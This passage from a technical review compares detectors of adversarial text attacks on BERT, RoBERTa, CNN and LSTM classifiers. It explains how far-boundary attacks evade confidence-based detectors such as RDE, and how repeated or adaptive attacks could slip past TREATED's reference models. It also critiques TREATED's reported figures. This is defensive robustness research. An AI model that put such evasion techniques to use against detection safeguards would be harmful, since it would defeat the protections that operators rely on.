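| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
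| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 95.3 |

FGWS improved slightly on the stronger attacks and overtook RDE in the last row. The seemingly small drops in RDE's AUC reflect large increases in ranking errors. At an AUC of 97.2, RDE ranks a random clean text as more suspicious than a random adversarial one 2.8% of the time. At 92.0, it does so 8.0% of the time, almost three times as often. The stronger attacks need only moderately more queries. With TextFooler on RoBERTa, the average number per text rose from 625 to 786.

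Yoo and colleagues propose a repair called RDE+, which updates the victim's weights using 80 texts from ordinary attacks, in five steps of 16 texts each. The updates make the victim's label probabilities for such texts more equal, which moves the texts back towards the boundary, where RDE can detect them. RDE+ recovered between 28% and 64% of the lost AUC, and RoBERTa's accuracy on clean texts hardly changed (95.1% before, 95.2% after).

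The repair needs attack examples, though, so it loses RDE's main advantage. Yoo and colleagues describe these examples as attacks the defender has already detected, but in their experiment they took the examples from a held-out set of known adversarial texts. If attacks are rare, most texts flagged in real traffic would be false alarms, and someone would have to separate the real attacks by hand.

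### Low confidence as a shortcut

Yin and colleagues argue that the problem is worse than this test suggests. They measured the gap between the victim model's probabilities for its two most likely labels, and found that it was small for the attacks RDE caught and large for those it missed. They conclude that RDE finds texts near the decision boundary rather than adversarial texts.

A simpler detector flags the texts on which the victim model's highest label probability is lowest. It needs no Gaussian and no access to the model's features. In Yin and colleagues' tests on ordinary attacks against BERT, this detector had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of 16 combinations of attack and dataset. For such attacks, modeling the features as RDE does may add little to the confidence score that the victim model already provides.

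They then built far-boundary versions of two word-level and two character-level attacks. These versions continue until the victim's probability for the wrong label reaches 0.9, or 0.7 on SNLI, a dataset where the model judges how two sentences relate. With these thresholds, the victim is on average about as confident in the adversarial texts as in clean ones.

Pushing a text far past the decision boundary often requires little extra effort. In a comment on American football, changing "rock" to "trembles" flipped the label with 57% confidence, and also changing "still" to "again" raised the confidence to 95%. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 95.1% to 94.8% when it pushed texts this far, and it used 108 queries per text instead of 95. BAE's success rate fell more, from 58.9% to 52.2%. Human raters scored how well the edits preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the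 average on SST-2 was 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones.

### ADDMU: testing whether confidence holds up

Yin and colleagues' own detector, ADDMU, assumes that a confident prediction can still be fragile, and measures this fragility in two ways.

Model uncertainty shows how much the prediction varies when parts of the victim are switched off. ADDMU runs the text through the victim several times, each time setting a random fifth of the internal values to zero, a technique called dropout. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of label i in run j, and p̄ᵢ its average over N runs, then with C labels

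MU(x) = (1 / C) Σᵢ (1 / N) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²

Data uncertainty shows how much the prediction depends on particular words. ADDMU makes M copies of the text, hides a random 10 to 40% of the tokens in each, and measures how much probability the originally predicted label y loses on average:

DU(x) = (1 / M) Σᵢ (1 − p_y(xᵢ))

If the wrong label depends on two substituted words, hiding either one may well restore the right label. A clean review usually contains several words that indicate its verdict, so you can hide a few without changing the label.

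ADDMU combines the two scores by converting each into a p-value, the share of clean training texts with at least as high a score, and multiplying the p-values. A lower product means the text is more suspicious. For example, if 10% of clean texts have at least as much model uncertainty as the incoming text and 5% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product is 0.005.

The table compares the detectors on TextFooler attacks against BERT. It gives each detector's TPR in percent at an FPR of 10%, first for the ordinary attack and then for the far-boundary version.

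| Dataset | Highest probability | RDE | FGWS | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0 → 31.2 | 62.9 → 31.9 | 62.9 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 62.0 |
| AG-News | 95.2 → 82.0 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 99.2 → 97.5 |
| Yelp | 73.9 → 66.0 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 67.1 → 72.2 | 78.7 → 72.8 |
| SNLI | 56.7 → 26.8 | 46.3 → 43.1 | 48.5 → 52.1 | 68.9 → 53.6 |

RDE's TPR fell by about half on SST-2 and by more than half on Yelp. The Yelp figures should be read with some caution, because RDE caught only 72% of ordinary TextFooler attacks there, compared with 98% in Yoo and colleagues' test and 96% in Zhu and colleagues'. The teams may have used victim models that were trained differently. On SST-2 and AG-News, the results for ordinary attacks closely match the original ones, so the drops there are more reliable.

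Yin and colleagues also write that earlier detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary attacks. This is misleading because they compare F1 scores with 50%, the score a detector would get by flagging half of all texts at random. They fix the FPR at 10%, and at that rate flagging texts at random gives an F1 of about 17%. RDE's F1 was 30% or more, and its AUC on far-boundary attacks was 73 to 93, compared with 50 for guessing. It still detects many of these attacks, though far fewer than before.

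Yin and colleagues report that ADDMU raised the AUC across all tests by 3.6 points on ordinary attacks and 6.0 points on far-boundary ones. FGWS, which doesn't depend on the boundary, came within two points of ADDMU's TPR on three of the four datasets in the table. FGWS did much worse on the far-boundary version of BAE, catching 20% of attacks on SST-2 while ADDMU caught 51%. On SNLI, ADDMU caught only 35% of these far-boundary attacks.

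ADDMU also outperformed RDE in a small experiment where the victim model was a bidirectional LSTM. Its F1 was 88 to 94%, while RDE's was 16 to 33%, at worst no better than random flagging. This suggests that RDE depends on the arrangement of the victim model's features, which may be much less orderly in models other than BERT and RoBERTa.

Yin and colleagues call ADDMU unsupervised, but they used 100 attacked texts to choose its settings. For BERT on the three single-text datasets, the settings they describe require roughly 200 runs of the victim per incoming text. Although ADDMU reads only the victim's output probabilities, the defender must be able to switch on dropout, which an ordinary web interface doesn't allow.

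### UAPAD: a fixed push towards the boundary

Some later detectors explicitly rely on closeness to the decision boundary. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduced UAPAD, which adds one precomputed vector to the embeddings of every incoming text and flags the text if the victim's predicted label changes. The vector is a universal perturbation, which means that it changes the victim's prediction on most texts if it is strong enough. When it is weaker, it should change the prediction only on texts that already lie near the boundary. The defender can compute the vector without the victim's training texts, and detection takes only two runs of the victim per text.

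UAPAD had the highest accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons with other detectors, including RDE. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) later measured UAPAD's accuracy against PWWS at 69 to 94% on four datasets, with half of each test set clean. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Rusert chose the strength of the push that worked best for each victim and dataset. On IMDB, UAPAD reached 70 to 77% and FGWS 82 to 91%, although PWWS is the attack that suits FGWS best. Both studies used attacks in their ordinary form. A far-boundary attack would probably be harder for UAPAD to detect, because a push that overturns a prediction made with 52% confidence may not overturn one made with 95%.

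## How TREATED builds reference models and why disagreement should reveal an attack

FGWS, RDE and ADDMU look for traces of an attack in the text or in the victim model's response to it. TREATED instead compares the labels that several other models, called reference models, give to the same text. Zhu and colleagues arrive at this idea through a thought experiment.

### From a perfect classifier to imperfect references

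If the defender had a classifier that was never wrong, comparing its labels with the victim model's would expose every mistake the victim makes, however the attacker had changed the text. This comparison doesn't depend on rare words, misspellings or closeness to the decision boundary, so it seems to need no assumption about the attack.

A defender with a perfect classifier would not need the victim model, so Zhu and colleagues use a set of fallible reference models instead. The method requires these models to nearly always agree with each other on clean texts and usually disagree on texts that fool the victim. The defender therefore wants a high p, the probability that all the references agree on a clean text, and a low q, the probability that they all agree on an adversarial one.

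### How much a disagreement proves

The paper gives two formulas for the probability that a text is adversarial:

P(adversarial | references agree) = q / (p + q)

P(adversarial | references disagree) = (1 − q) / (2 − p − q)

With the paper's example values of p = 0.95 and q = 0.1, the references agree on 950 of 1,000 clean texts and 100 of 1,000 adversarial ones. A text from this set on which they agree is therefore adversarial with probability 100/1,050, or 0.095. They disagree on the other 50 clean texts and 900 adversarial ones, so a text on which they disagree is adversarial with probability 900/950, or 0.947.

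The calculation only works because the two groups are the same size. The formulas assume that half of all incoming texts are adversarial, as in TREATED's test sets, although the paper doesn't mention this. If the base rate is r, Bayes' rule gives

P(adversarial | references agree) = rq / [rq + (1 − r)p]

P(adversarial | references disagree) = r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)(1 − p)]

and setting r to one half gives back the paper's versions. The table keeps p = 0.95 and q = 0.1 and changes only the base rate.

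| Adversarial share of all texts | Probability of an attack if references disagree | Probability of an attack if references agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

If 1% of 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial, the references disagree on 90 of the 100 adversarial texts and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 disagreements come from an attack.

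When attacks are rare, raising p helps much more than lowering q. With a base rate of 1% and p = 0.95, lowering q to 0 would raise the share of flagged texts that are adversarial only from 15.4% to 16.8%. With p = 0.99, that share would be 38% even if the references agreed on 40% of adversarial texts. A defender who expects few attacks should therefore accept more misses to get references that almost never disagree on clean text.

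Other detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, studied detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. Their best detector had an F1 of almost 0.99 on held-out data. They calculate that its precision would be 89% if one text in ten were an attack, but 7% if one in a thousand were. Combining several models can lower precision further. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, a single detector had a precision of 57% at a base rate of 1%, while an ensemble had 13% because its FPR was more than nine times as high.

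Nearly all of the theoretical analysis consists of the two formulas, which convert p and q into probabilities but do not determine what values of p and q a defender can achieve. The formulas are not bounds, although Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that they prove upper and lower bounds on detection accuracy.

### Why a high p and a low q are hard to combine

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria seem to conflict. Models that agree on clean text have usually learned much the same things, so they share weaknesses, and an adversarial example made against one is likely to transfer to the others, which then give the same wrong label. Models different enough to avoid this will also disagree more often on clean text.

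Five classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a two-label task, about as accurate as TREATED's victim models are on IMDB, would all agree on only 59% of clean texts (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) if their errors were independent. To reach p = 0.95 with independent errors, each would have to be about 99% accurate. References of ordinary accuracy can therefore reach a p that high only if they mostly fail on the same clean texts, but they also have to fail on different adversarial texts.

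If the detector flags any disagreement, adding a reference can turn agreement into disagreement but never the reverse. It can therefore only lower p and q or leave them unchanged. Lower values mean fewer missed attacks but more false alarms.

One theoretical result might seem to rule out a high p with a low q. *TRS* (2021), a paper on making ensembles of image classifiers robust, contains a lemma about two classifiers that are each wrong on at most a share ε of clean inputs. It states that they disagree on attacked inputs with probability at most 2ε + ρ. Here ρ limits the total variation distance between clean and attacked inputs. To find this distance, take any property an input can have, compare how common it is in the two groups, and look for the property with the largest gap. "The two classifiers agree" is itself such a property, so the rate of agreement can't differ between the groups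 by more than ρ. The same reasoning applies to any number of references and gives

p − q ≤ ρ

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) summarizes the lemma as showing that accurate models make similar predictions when adversarial inputs are distributed much like the original data. If attackers could keep ρ small, no set of reference models could detect their attacks by disagreement.

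For genuine adversarial examples, though, ρ can't be small. Whether the victim mislabels a text is also a property of that text. A victim with 90% accuracy mislabels 10% of clean texts and, by definition, every adversarial one, so ρ is at least 0.9. The paper's example requires a gap of only 0.85 between p and q, which the inequality allows. The lemma restricts disagreement only when most attacks fail or when they change the true label, and in the second case the victim isn't wrong. So the conflict between p and q is a tendency of trained models, and a clever construction might avoid it.

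One option is to train for both criteria directly. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, did this for images, with five networks trained together to minimize

J = Jₑ + λJₐ

Jₑ is the networks' average error on clean images, and Jₐ is their average agreement on the same images with random noise added. Two networks' agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the probabilities they give that label. Two networks that both output (0.9, 0.1) score 0.82, while two that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) score 0.26. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and disagreement on noisy ones.

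The method also made the networks disagree on many harmless images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ensemble flagged 4.6% of clean images but 39% of images with random, non-adversarial noise. Reference models for text could similarly disagree on a review full of ordinary typos.

### When references agree on the correct label

The thought experiment compares the victim with a reference, but p and q in the formulas describe whether the references agree with each other. If every reference were perfect, they would all give an adversarial text its true label, and q would be 1. A detector that looked only for disagreement among the references would then miss every attack, even though the victim's label differed from all of theirs.

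Imperfect references have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose there are two labels and three references, and an adversarial text fools each reference independently with probability t. The references agree if the text fools all of them or none of them, so they agree with probability q = t³ + (1 − t)³. If the detector also compares their labels with the victim's, it misses the attack only when the text fools all three, which has probability t³.

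| Chance of fooling each reference (t) | Missed if only references are compared | Missed if the victim is compared as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

In this range, more robust references improve the detector if it takes the victim model into account, but make it worse otherwise. Real references tend to be fooled by the same inputs, which would raise the numbers in both columns, but the pattern would remain.

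Including the victim can't cause the detector to miss an attack it would otherwise catch, because if two references give different labels, at least one of them must also differ from the victim. It does add some false alarms on clean texts where the references agree with each other but not with the victim. In some of those cases the victim has made an ordinary mistake, which the defender may be glad to know about.

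Bagnall and colleagues' results suggest that models often agree on the correct label for an adversarial image. Their ensemble is the classifier, so there is no separate victim to compare it with. They tested it on images from the strong C&W attack, made by an attacker who didn't know about the defence. The ensemble flagged only 6% of these images on CIFAR-10 and classified half of the rest correctly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it flagged 3% and classified 82% of the rest correctly. If the correctly classified images had fooled a separate victim, comparing its labels with the ensemble's would have exposed them all.

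### Splitting the victim's embedding layer

Zhu and colleagues want reference models that are alike on clean text but not on adversarial text, so they start with the embedding layer, where an attack enters the model. Any edit to a text, whether to a letter or a word, changes the vectors that this layer passes on. They split the victim's embedding layer into N parts, and each part forms one reference model together with the later layers. The references share those later layers and learn the task together.

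The shared layers and joint training should keep p high, because the references process their inputs in the same way. The split should keep q low. Zhu and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the harm from an adversarial text is divided among the references, so it transfers less easily from one to another.

To see how this could work in a simplified case, suppose the victim's score for the correct label is the sum of contributions from three parts of the embedding, and each reference uses only one part. A model predicts the correct label if its score is positive and the wrong one if it is negative.

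| Text | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C | Victim (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| Attack stops when the label flips | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Attack continues | −1.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −3.0 |

All three references agree on the clean text. The attacker only needs to push the sum below zero, and in the second row most of the drop comes from A. The victim is wrong, but B and C are still right, and the disagreement reveals the attack.

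The third row suggests that TREATED, like RDE, may depend on the attack stopping early. If the attacker keeps editing until the victim is confident in the wrong label, all three references may be wrong and agree again. The example proves nothing about TREATED itself, because a real network doesn't simply add up the parts.

The main theorems in *TRS* offer some support for splitting the embedding. They link transfer to the models' loss gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input increases each model's error fastest. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that increases one model's error will tend to increase the other's. If each TREATED reference uses a separate set of the numbers in a token's vector, their gradients are at right angles, since changing the numbers one reference uses has no effect on the others.

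The theorems guarantee low transfer only if the models have dissimilar gradients and are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0% accuracy under one strong attack, compared with 93% for one also trained for smoothness. The theorems also concern small, continuous changes to the input, whereas replacing a word usually changes the numerical input to every reference model at once, so TREATED has to rely on the models reacting differently.

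### What the description leaves out

Zhu and colleagues describe the construction in a single paragraph and don't give N, the number of reference models. Because N affects both p and q, omitting it makes the method hard to reproduce or compare fairly with others.

TREATED doesn't explain how it splits the embedding layer. It may cut each vector into pieces, so that with N = 3 each reference would get 100 numbers from a 300-number vector. The later layers expect all 300, so they would have to be narrower or the missing numbers would have to be filled in. Alternatively, it may write the embedding table as a sum of N tables of the original size and give one to each reference. The shared layers would then fit unchanged, but the references' gradients would no longer have to be at right angles to each other.

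The joint training is equally unclear. The paper gives no loss function, so we don't know whether the training rewards agreement on clean texts or only correct labels. It also doesn't specify whether the references share the victim's own later layers or a copy of them. Retraining the victim's own layers would change the model the detector is supposed to protect. Zhu and colleagues list avoiding retraining as an advantage of detectors, but TREATED needs at least some additional training. It also needs access to the victim's weights and presumably to its training texts. Sharing layers saves memory but not much computation, because each reference has to process its own version of the text.

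The paper's most important omission is the decision rule. It doesn't specify whether one dissenting reference is enough to flag a text, or whether the victim's label counts. In the test of PWWS against an LSTM, the reported TPR and FPR equal 1 − q and 1 − p, as they would if the detector flagged any disagreement among the models that p and q cover. The numbers don't match for the other two victim models, so the rule or the test texts may have differed between experiments. Even for the LSTM, the match doesn't show whether the victim was one of the models compared, and so whether TREATED can catch an attack that fools the victim but none of the references.

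## What TREATED's experiments show

Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested TREATED on the two film-review datasets that Mozes and colleagues had used for FGWS: SST-2, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains longer reviews. The victim models were a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa. The five attacks included PWWS, Genetic and TextBugger, and covered word edits, character edits and a mixture of the two. The results depended much more on the victim model than on the kind of edit.

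### Strong results with a small network

With a CNN as the victim on IMDB, TREATED reached an F1 of about 95% on character edits, word edits and the mixture. When half of the test texts are adversarial, F1 follows directly from the two error rates:

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

An F1 of 95% requires a true positive rate of at least 90% and a false positive rate of at most 11%. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean texts.

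FGWS does worse than TREATED on this kind of victim. In Mozes and colleagues' tests with a CNN on IMDB, its F1 was 83.9% on PWWS and 83.5% on Genetic, about 11 points below TREATED's score on word edits. FGWS also usually fails on misspellings, while TREATED scored about the same on all three kinds of edit. That consistency is the best evidence for the claim that TREATED works at every perturbation level, at least for the levels tested.

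Zhu, Gu and colleagues also ran the detector with ordinarily trained reference models, without TREATED's special construction. The F1 dropped to between 71% and 75%. Attacks make up half of the test set, so a detector that flagged every text would score 66.7%, because it would catch all the attacks and half of its flags would be correct. That comparison is a bit unfair to the ordinary references, since F1 reflects false alarms only weakly on such a test set, but 71% is still a low score.

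So the way TREATED constructs its references contributes a lot, and comparing whatever models are available is not enough. This is the main experimental support for the idea that dividing the embedding layer keeps an attack from transferring to all the references. But the references also share their later layers and are trained together on the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

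### Weak results with RoBERTa

With RoBERTa as the victim model, the F1 was only 61% to 76%. TextBugger was the hardest attack to detect. TREATED caught 49.9% of its adversarial texts (TPR) and wrongly flagged 12.65% of clean texts (FPR). The formula above gives an F1 of 61.4% for these rates, which is lower than the F1 for flagging every text.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues also measured how often the references agree. For RoBERTa, p was 0.884 and q was 0.501, far from the 0.95 and 0.1 in their example. Putting both pairs into Bayes' rule shows how much less a disagreement proves for RoBERTa:

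| Probability that a text is adversarial | Example (p = 0.95, q = 0.1) | RoBERTa (p = 0.884, q = 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| References disagree, half of all texts adversarial | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| References agree, half of all texts adversarial | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| References disagree, 1% of all texts adversarial | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| References agree, 1% of all texts adversarial | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In the last row, passing the check lowers the probability that a text is adversarial only from 1% to 0.6%, so agreement among the references provides little reassurance.

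Most of the shortfall comes from q. The references for RoBERTa agree on clean text somewhat less often than the example assumes, but they agree on adversarial text five times as often as it assumes. This may be because they share more of the model. A CNN for text has little above its embedding layer, so dividing that layer changes a large part of the model. RoBERTa passes the embeddings through many pre-trained layers, and if the references share all of those, they probably share most of RoBERTa's weaknesses too. Zhu, Gu and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation.

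TREATED works best on the CNN, but few defenders would choose that model, so the weak results on other models matter more in practice. In Mozes and colleagues' tests on IMDB, the CNN was less accurate than RoBERTa both on clean reviews (86.0% versus 93.4%) and under the PWWS attack (10.2% versus 41.0%).

FGWS also appears to be the better detector on RoBERTa. Mozes and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of 82.3% against PWWS on IMDB, while TREATED reached 75.5%. Against Genetic, FGWS scored 85.4% and TREATED scored 69.0%. Yoo and colleagues later reran FGWS against PWWS on IMDB with RoBERTa and measured an F1 of 90.7%.

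Differences in set-up could affect these gaps. Each team trained its own RoBERTa and generated its own adversarial texts. FGWS also used attack examples to set its frequency threshold, which may account for some of its lead. But FGWS's scores against the two attacks on IMDB hardly change from the CNN to RoBERTa, while TREATED's fall by about 20 points or more. Differences in set-up seem unlikely to explain all of that contrast.

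Zhu, Gu and colleagues report accuracy losses of 3.5 and 2.6 points on clean text. FGWS's word replacements lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.9 points on SST-2 and by almost nothing on IMDB, where the LSTM gained a point. For a detector that blocks suspicious texts, however, the FPR is a better measure of the harm to clean text, because a clean review that the detector blocks doesn't get a correct label either.

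### Baseline figures from the wrong row

The TREATED paper compares its results on SST-2 with those of FGWS. For the LSTM, it reports FGWS F1 scores of 63.9% on PWWS and 60.3% on Genetic. In Mozes and colleagues' paper, these are the scores for the CNN, and the LSTM scores are 63.4% and 62.8%.

The error hardly affects F1 but does affect the other measure in the comparison, the improvement in accuracy under attack. For FGWS, this improvement is the victim's accuracy after the word replacements minus its accuracy before them. The table gives this difference, recalculated for both victims, in percentage points.

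| Attack on SST-2 | FGWS, as listed for the LSTM | FGWS's own paper, CNN | FGWS's own paper, LSTM | TREATED, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | +30.0 | 28.1 → 58.1 (+30.0) | 28.6 → 67.2 (+38.6) | +35.7 |
| Genetic | +29.2 | 19.6 → 48.8 (+29.2) | 21.3 → 61.1 (+39.8) | +33.5 |

All four figures, two for F1 and two for accuracy, match the CNN figures to the last decimal, so coincidence is very unlikely. TREATED leads FGWS by 5.7 points on PWWS and 4.3 on Genetic with the figures as printed, but trails it by 2.9 and 6.3 points with the LSTM figures.

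The mistake could also be in the heading. If Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested TREATED on a CNN in this row, they compared it with the right figures and only the label is wrong. Either way, the exact match suggests that they copied the FGWS results instead of running FGWS on their own victim model. If so, the two detectors were tested on different adversarial texts, and a lead of a few points in either direction is weak evidence that one is better.

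It is also unclear what an improvement in accuracy means for TREATED, because its paper describes no way to correct a text after flagging it. FGWS replaces words, which can restore the right label.

### Agreement rates and detection rates

For the LSTM on SST-2, the TPR equals 1 − q and the FPR equals 1 − p, as expected if the detector flags every disagreement among the references. With RoBERTa's p and q, the same rule would give a TPR of 49.9% and an FPR of 11.6%.

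The TextBugger test has exactly that TPR, and its FPR of 12.65% is only about one point too high. Measuring p on a different sample of 1,000 clean texts could easily produce a gap of that size. So the p and q for RoBERTa may come from the TextBugger test.

The values of p and q fit the PWWS test badly. With a TPR of 49.9% and an FPR of 11.6%, the F1 would be 61.8%, below the reported 75.5%. To reach 75.5% at the same FPR, TREATED would have to catch 68% of the attacks. If p and q describe PWWS, as they do for the LSTM, then something besides disagreement among the references must have triggered many of the flags.

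This could be because the detector also compares the victim's own label with the references' labels, which would raise the TPR above 1 − q. But the LSTM's TPR matches 1 − q, which counts against this explanation unless the extra comparison detected no additional examples there or the victim was already one of the models that p and q cover. The published numbers are compatible with more than one decision rule.

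### A result that may rest on 14 texts

For Genetic attacks on RoBERTa, the TREATED paper reports a TPR of 71.4%, an FPR of 35.71% and an F1 of 69.0%. The F1 is consistent with the other two figures, but the FPR can't come from 1,000 clean texts, the stated size of the clean half. Flagging 357 of them would give 35.70%, and flagging 358 would give 35.80%.

The row's three figures fit a detector that flagged ten of 14 adversarial texts (71.4%) and five of 14 clean ones (35.71%), which gives an F1 of 20/29, or 69.0%. They would also fit the same proportions of 28 or 42 texts of each kind. With up to 770 clean texts, a rate of 35.71% is possible only if the number of clean texts is a multiple of 14. The simplest reading is that the row is based on 14 pairs of texts.

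With so few texts, the rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 45% to 88% for the TPR and about 16% to 61% for the FPR. A detector that flagged 15 of the 28 texts at random would catch ten or more of the adversarial ones about 6% of the time. This row is therefore weak evidence that TREATED can detect Genetic attacks on RoBERTa at all, and equally weak evidence that it detects them less well than FGWS.

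A lack of successful attacks may explain the small number. The Genetic attack evolves populations of edited texts, which takes a long time on long reviews with a large model. Still, Mozes and colleagues were able to run it on 2,000 IMDB reviews, and the drop in RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% to 47.7% implies roughly 900 successes.

The FPR is also strange because it depends only on clean texts and so should be about the same for every attack on the same victim. If the true rate were 12.65%, as in the TextBugger test, five or more false alarms among 14 clean texts would occur only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the few reviews on which Genetic succeeded were unusual and hard for the reference models to classify even before the attack. That would be a problem for the paired test design in general, because the originals of successful attacks may not represent clean text as a whole.

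The FPR for TextBugger doesn't fit a set of 1,000 clean texts either, since 12.65% of 1,000 is 126.5 texts. Averaging over two runs or using a larger set of clean texts could explain this. The discrepancy is smaller than the one in the Genetic row, but it is another sign that some test sets may not have been built as described.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a site protects RoBERTa with TREATED and receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are TextBugger attacks. At the published rates, the detector catches 50 attacks and flags 1,252 of the 9,900 clean texts, so 3.8% of the flagged texts are attacks. For that share to reach half, a fifth of all incoming texts would have to be adversarial.

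The CNN results look much better, but most of the detector's alarms would still be false. With a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 495 of the 9,900 clean texts, so about one alarm in six would be real.

The FPR would probably be higher in practice, because the test set presumably leaves out clean texts that the victim mislabels. The RoBERTa that Mozes and colleagues tested on IMDB mislabeled 6.6% of clean reviews. If the victim had the same error rate and the references disagreed on half of those reviews, the FPR would rise from 12.65% to about 15%.

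An operator could still use such a detector to choose texts for a second, more expensive check. The operator would then check 1,302 texts instead of 10,000 and find half of the attacks. But blocking every flagged text, as the method is designed to do, would turn away about 25 innocent writers for each attack it stopped.

### Attacks and tasks outside the tests

The five attacks query only the victim model, so TREATED's reference models never influence the edits. Even so, about half of the TextBugger texts evaded detection when RoBERTa was the victim. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who sent two different adversarial versions of the same message would get at least one through about 75% of the time. The outcomes probably aren't fully independent, but the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about how the detector works. An adaptive attacker could do better by searching for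 edits that also fool the reference models.

The tests also leave out paraphrases and other rewriting of whole sentences. The way the references are built does not limit the method to small edits, since a rewritten sentence also enters the model through the embedding layer, but whether the references would disagree about such a sentence would have to be tested. This is the most serious gap in the paper's claim that the method is "universal", because rewriting by a language model was the most successful attack on GPT-4o in Sultana and colleagues' tests.

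Both datasets consist of film reviews with two possible labels, which could make TREATED look worse than it would on tasks with more labels. With two labels, three references fooled by an attack necessarily agree on the wrong one. With four labels, such as the news topics in AG-News, each fooled reference could give any of three wrong labels. If those labels were random, all three references would agree only one time in nine. Real attacks tend to push a text towards one particular label, so the advantage would be smaller. Models may also disagree more often on clean texts when there are more labels, so it is unclear whether TREATED would do better or worse overall.

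### How later work has received TREATED

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) includes TREATED in its overview of methods that identify or correct edited text. It calls TREATED "universal" and repeats the claim that the method makes no prior assumptions, but doesn't test this. It later states that methods of this class need a prior assumption about the type of attack and perform less well on new types, without explaining how this fits with its description of TREATED.

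The survey's table also lists TREATED as correcting adversarial texts, not just identifying them. The survey is probably using the word loosely, since it counts blocking a text as one way of correcting it. The table's entry for attacks includes synonym substitution and a strategy for ordering replacements. It omits the character edits, although TREATED's good results on those are part of what sets it apart from FGWS.

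Later work on detection has mostly used methods other than TREATED for comparison. The RTD-Guard paper, published in 2026 by Zhu and colleagues, a different team, sorts earlier detectors by what they require, such as attack examples, access to the victim's internals or many queries, but doesn't mention TREATED. It tests six earlier detectors, including FGWS and RDE. Against PWWS on IMDB with BERT as the victim, four of the six had an F1 of 89% or more. TREATED's 75.5% is lower, but the victim was RoBERTa, so the results aren't directly comparable.

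Three of the researchers behind TREATED soon studied a different kind of defence, adversarial training, which makes the classifier itself harder to fool instead of adding a detector (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*).

TREATED appears to have no public code and no independent replication, so its high scores on the CNN are unconfirmed. Anyone replicating it would have to choose details that the paper leaves out, and a score below 95% might only mean that they had chosen one of them differently.

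## SEPP and related detectors that compare separately trained models

TREATED's reference models share their later layers, and with RoBERTa as the victim they agreed on half of the attacked texts. Classifiers with no layers in common might agree less often. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021), short for "similarity estimation of predicted probabilities", compared five such classifiers: a CNN, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), and the large versions of three pre-trained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

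### From probability gaps to a verdict

The paper illustrates the idea with two negative film reviews. In one, the reviewer says that *Caddyshack II* is nothing compared to the original. The CNN classified it as positive after PWWS changed "script" to "hand" and "ace" to "genius". In the other, the reviewer prefers a cheap film version of a story to Spielberg's. The CNN misclassified this review too, although it was unedited. The table gives each classifier's probability for "positive".

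| Classifier | *Caddyshack II*, original | *Caddyshack II*, attacked | Spielberg review, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (victim) | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| BiLSTM | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| XLNet-large | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

SEPP turns each column into five numbers. If c is the label that the victim predicts, the first four numbers are the gaps

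|P_victim(c) − P_i(c)|

for each of the other classifiers i. The fifth is the count of classifiers that predict a different label from the victim. The original *Caddyshack II* review has gaps of 0.07 to 0.17 and a count of 0. The attacked version has gaps of 0.35 to 0.57 and a count of 4.

A small neural network takes the five numbers and predicts whether the victim's output is reliable. If the prediction is no, SEPP replaces the victim's probabilities with the average of the other four classifiers'. For the attacked review, this average is 22% positive and 78% negative, which restores the right label. SEPP has one such network for each possible victim, and another network that predicts which classifier the attacker targeted, in case the defender doesn't know.

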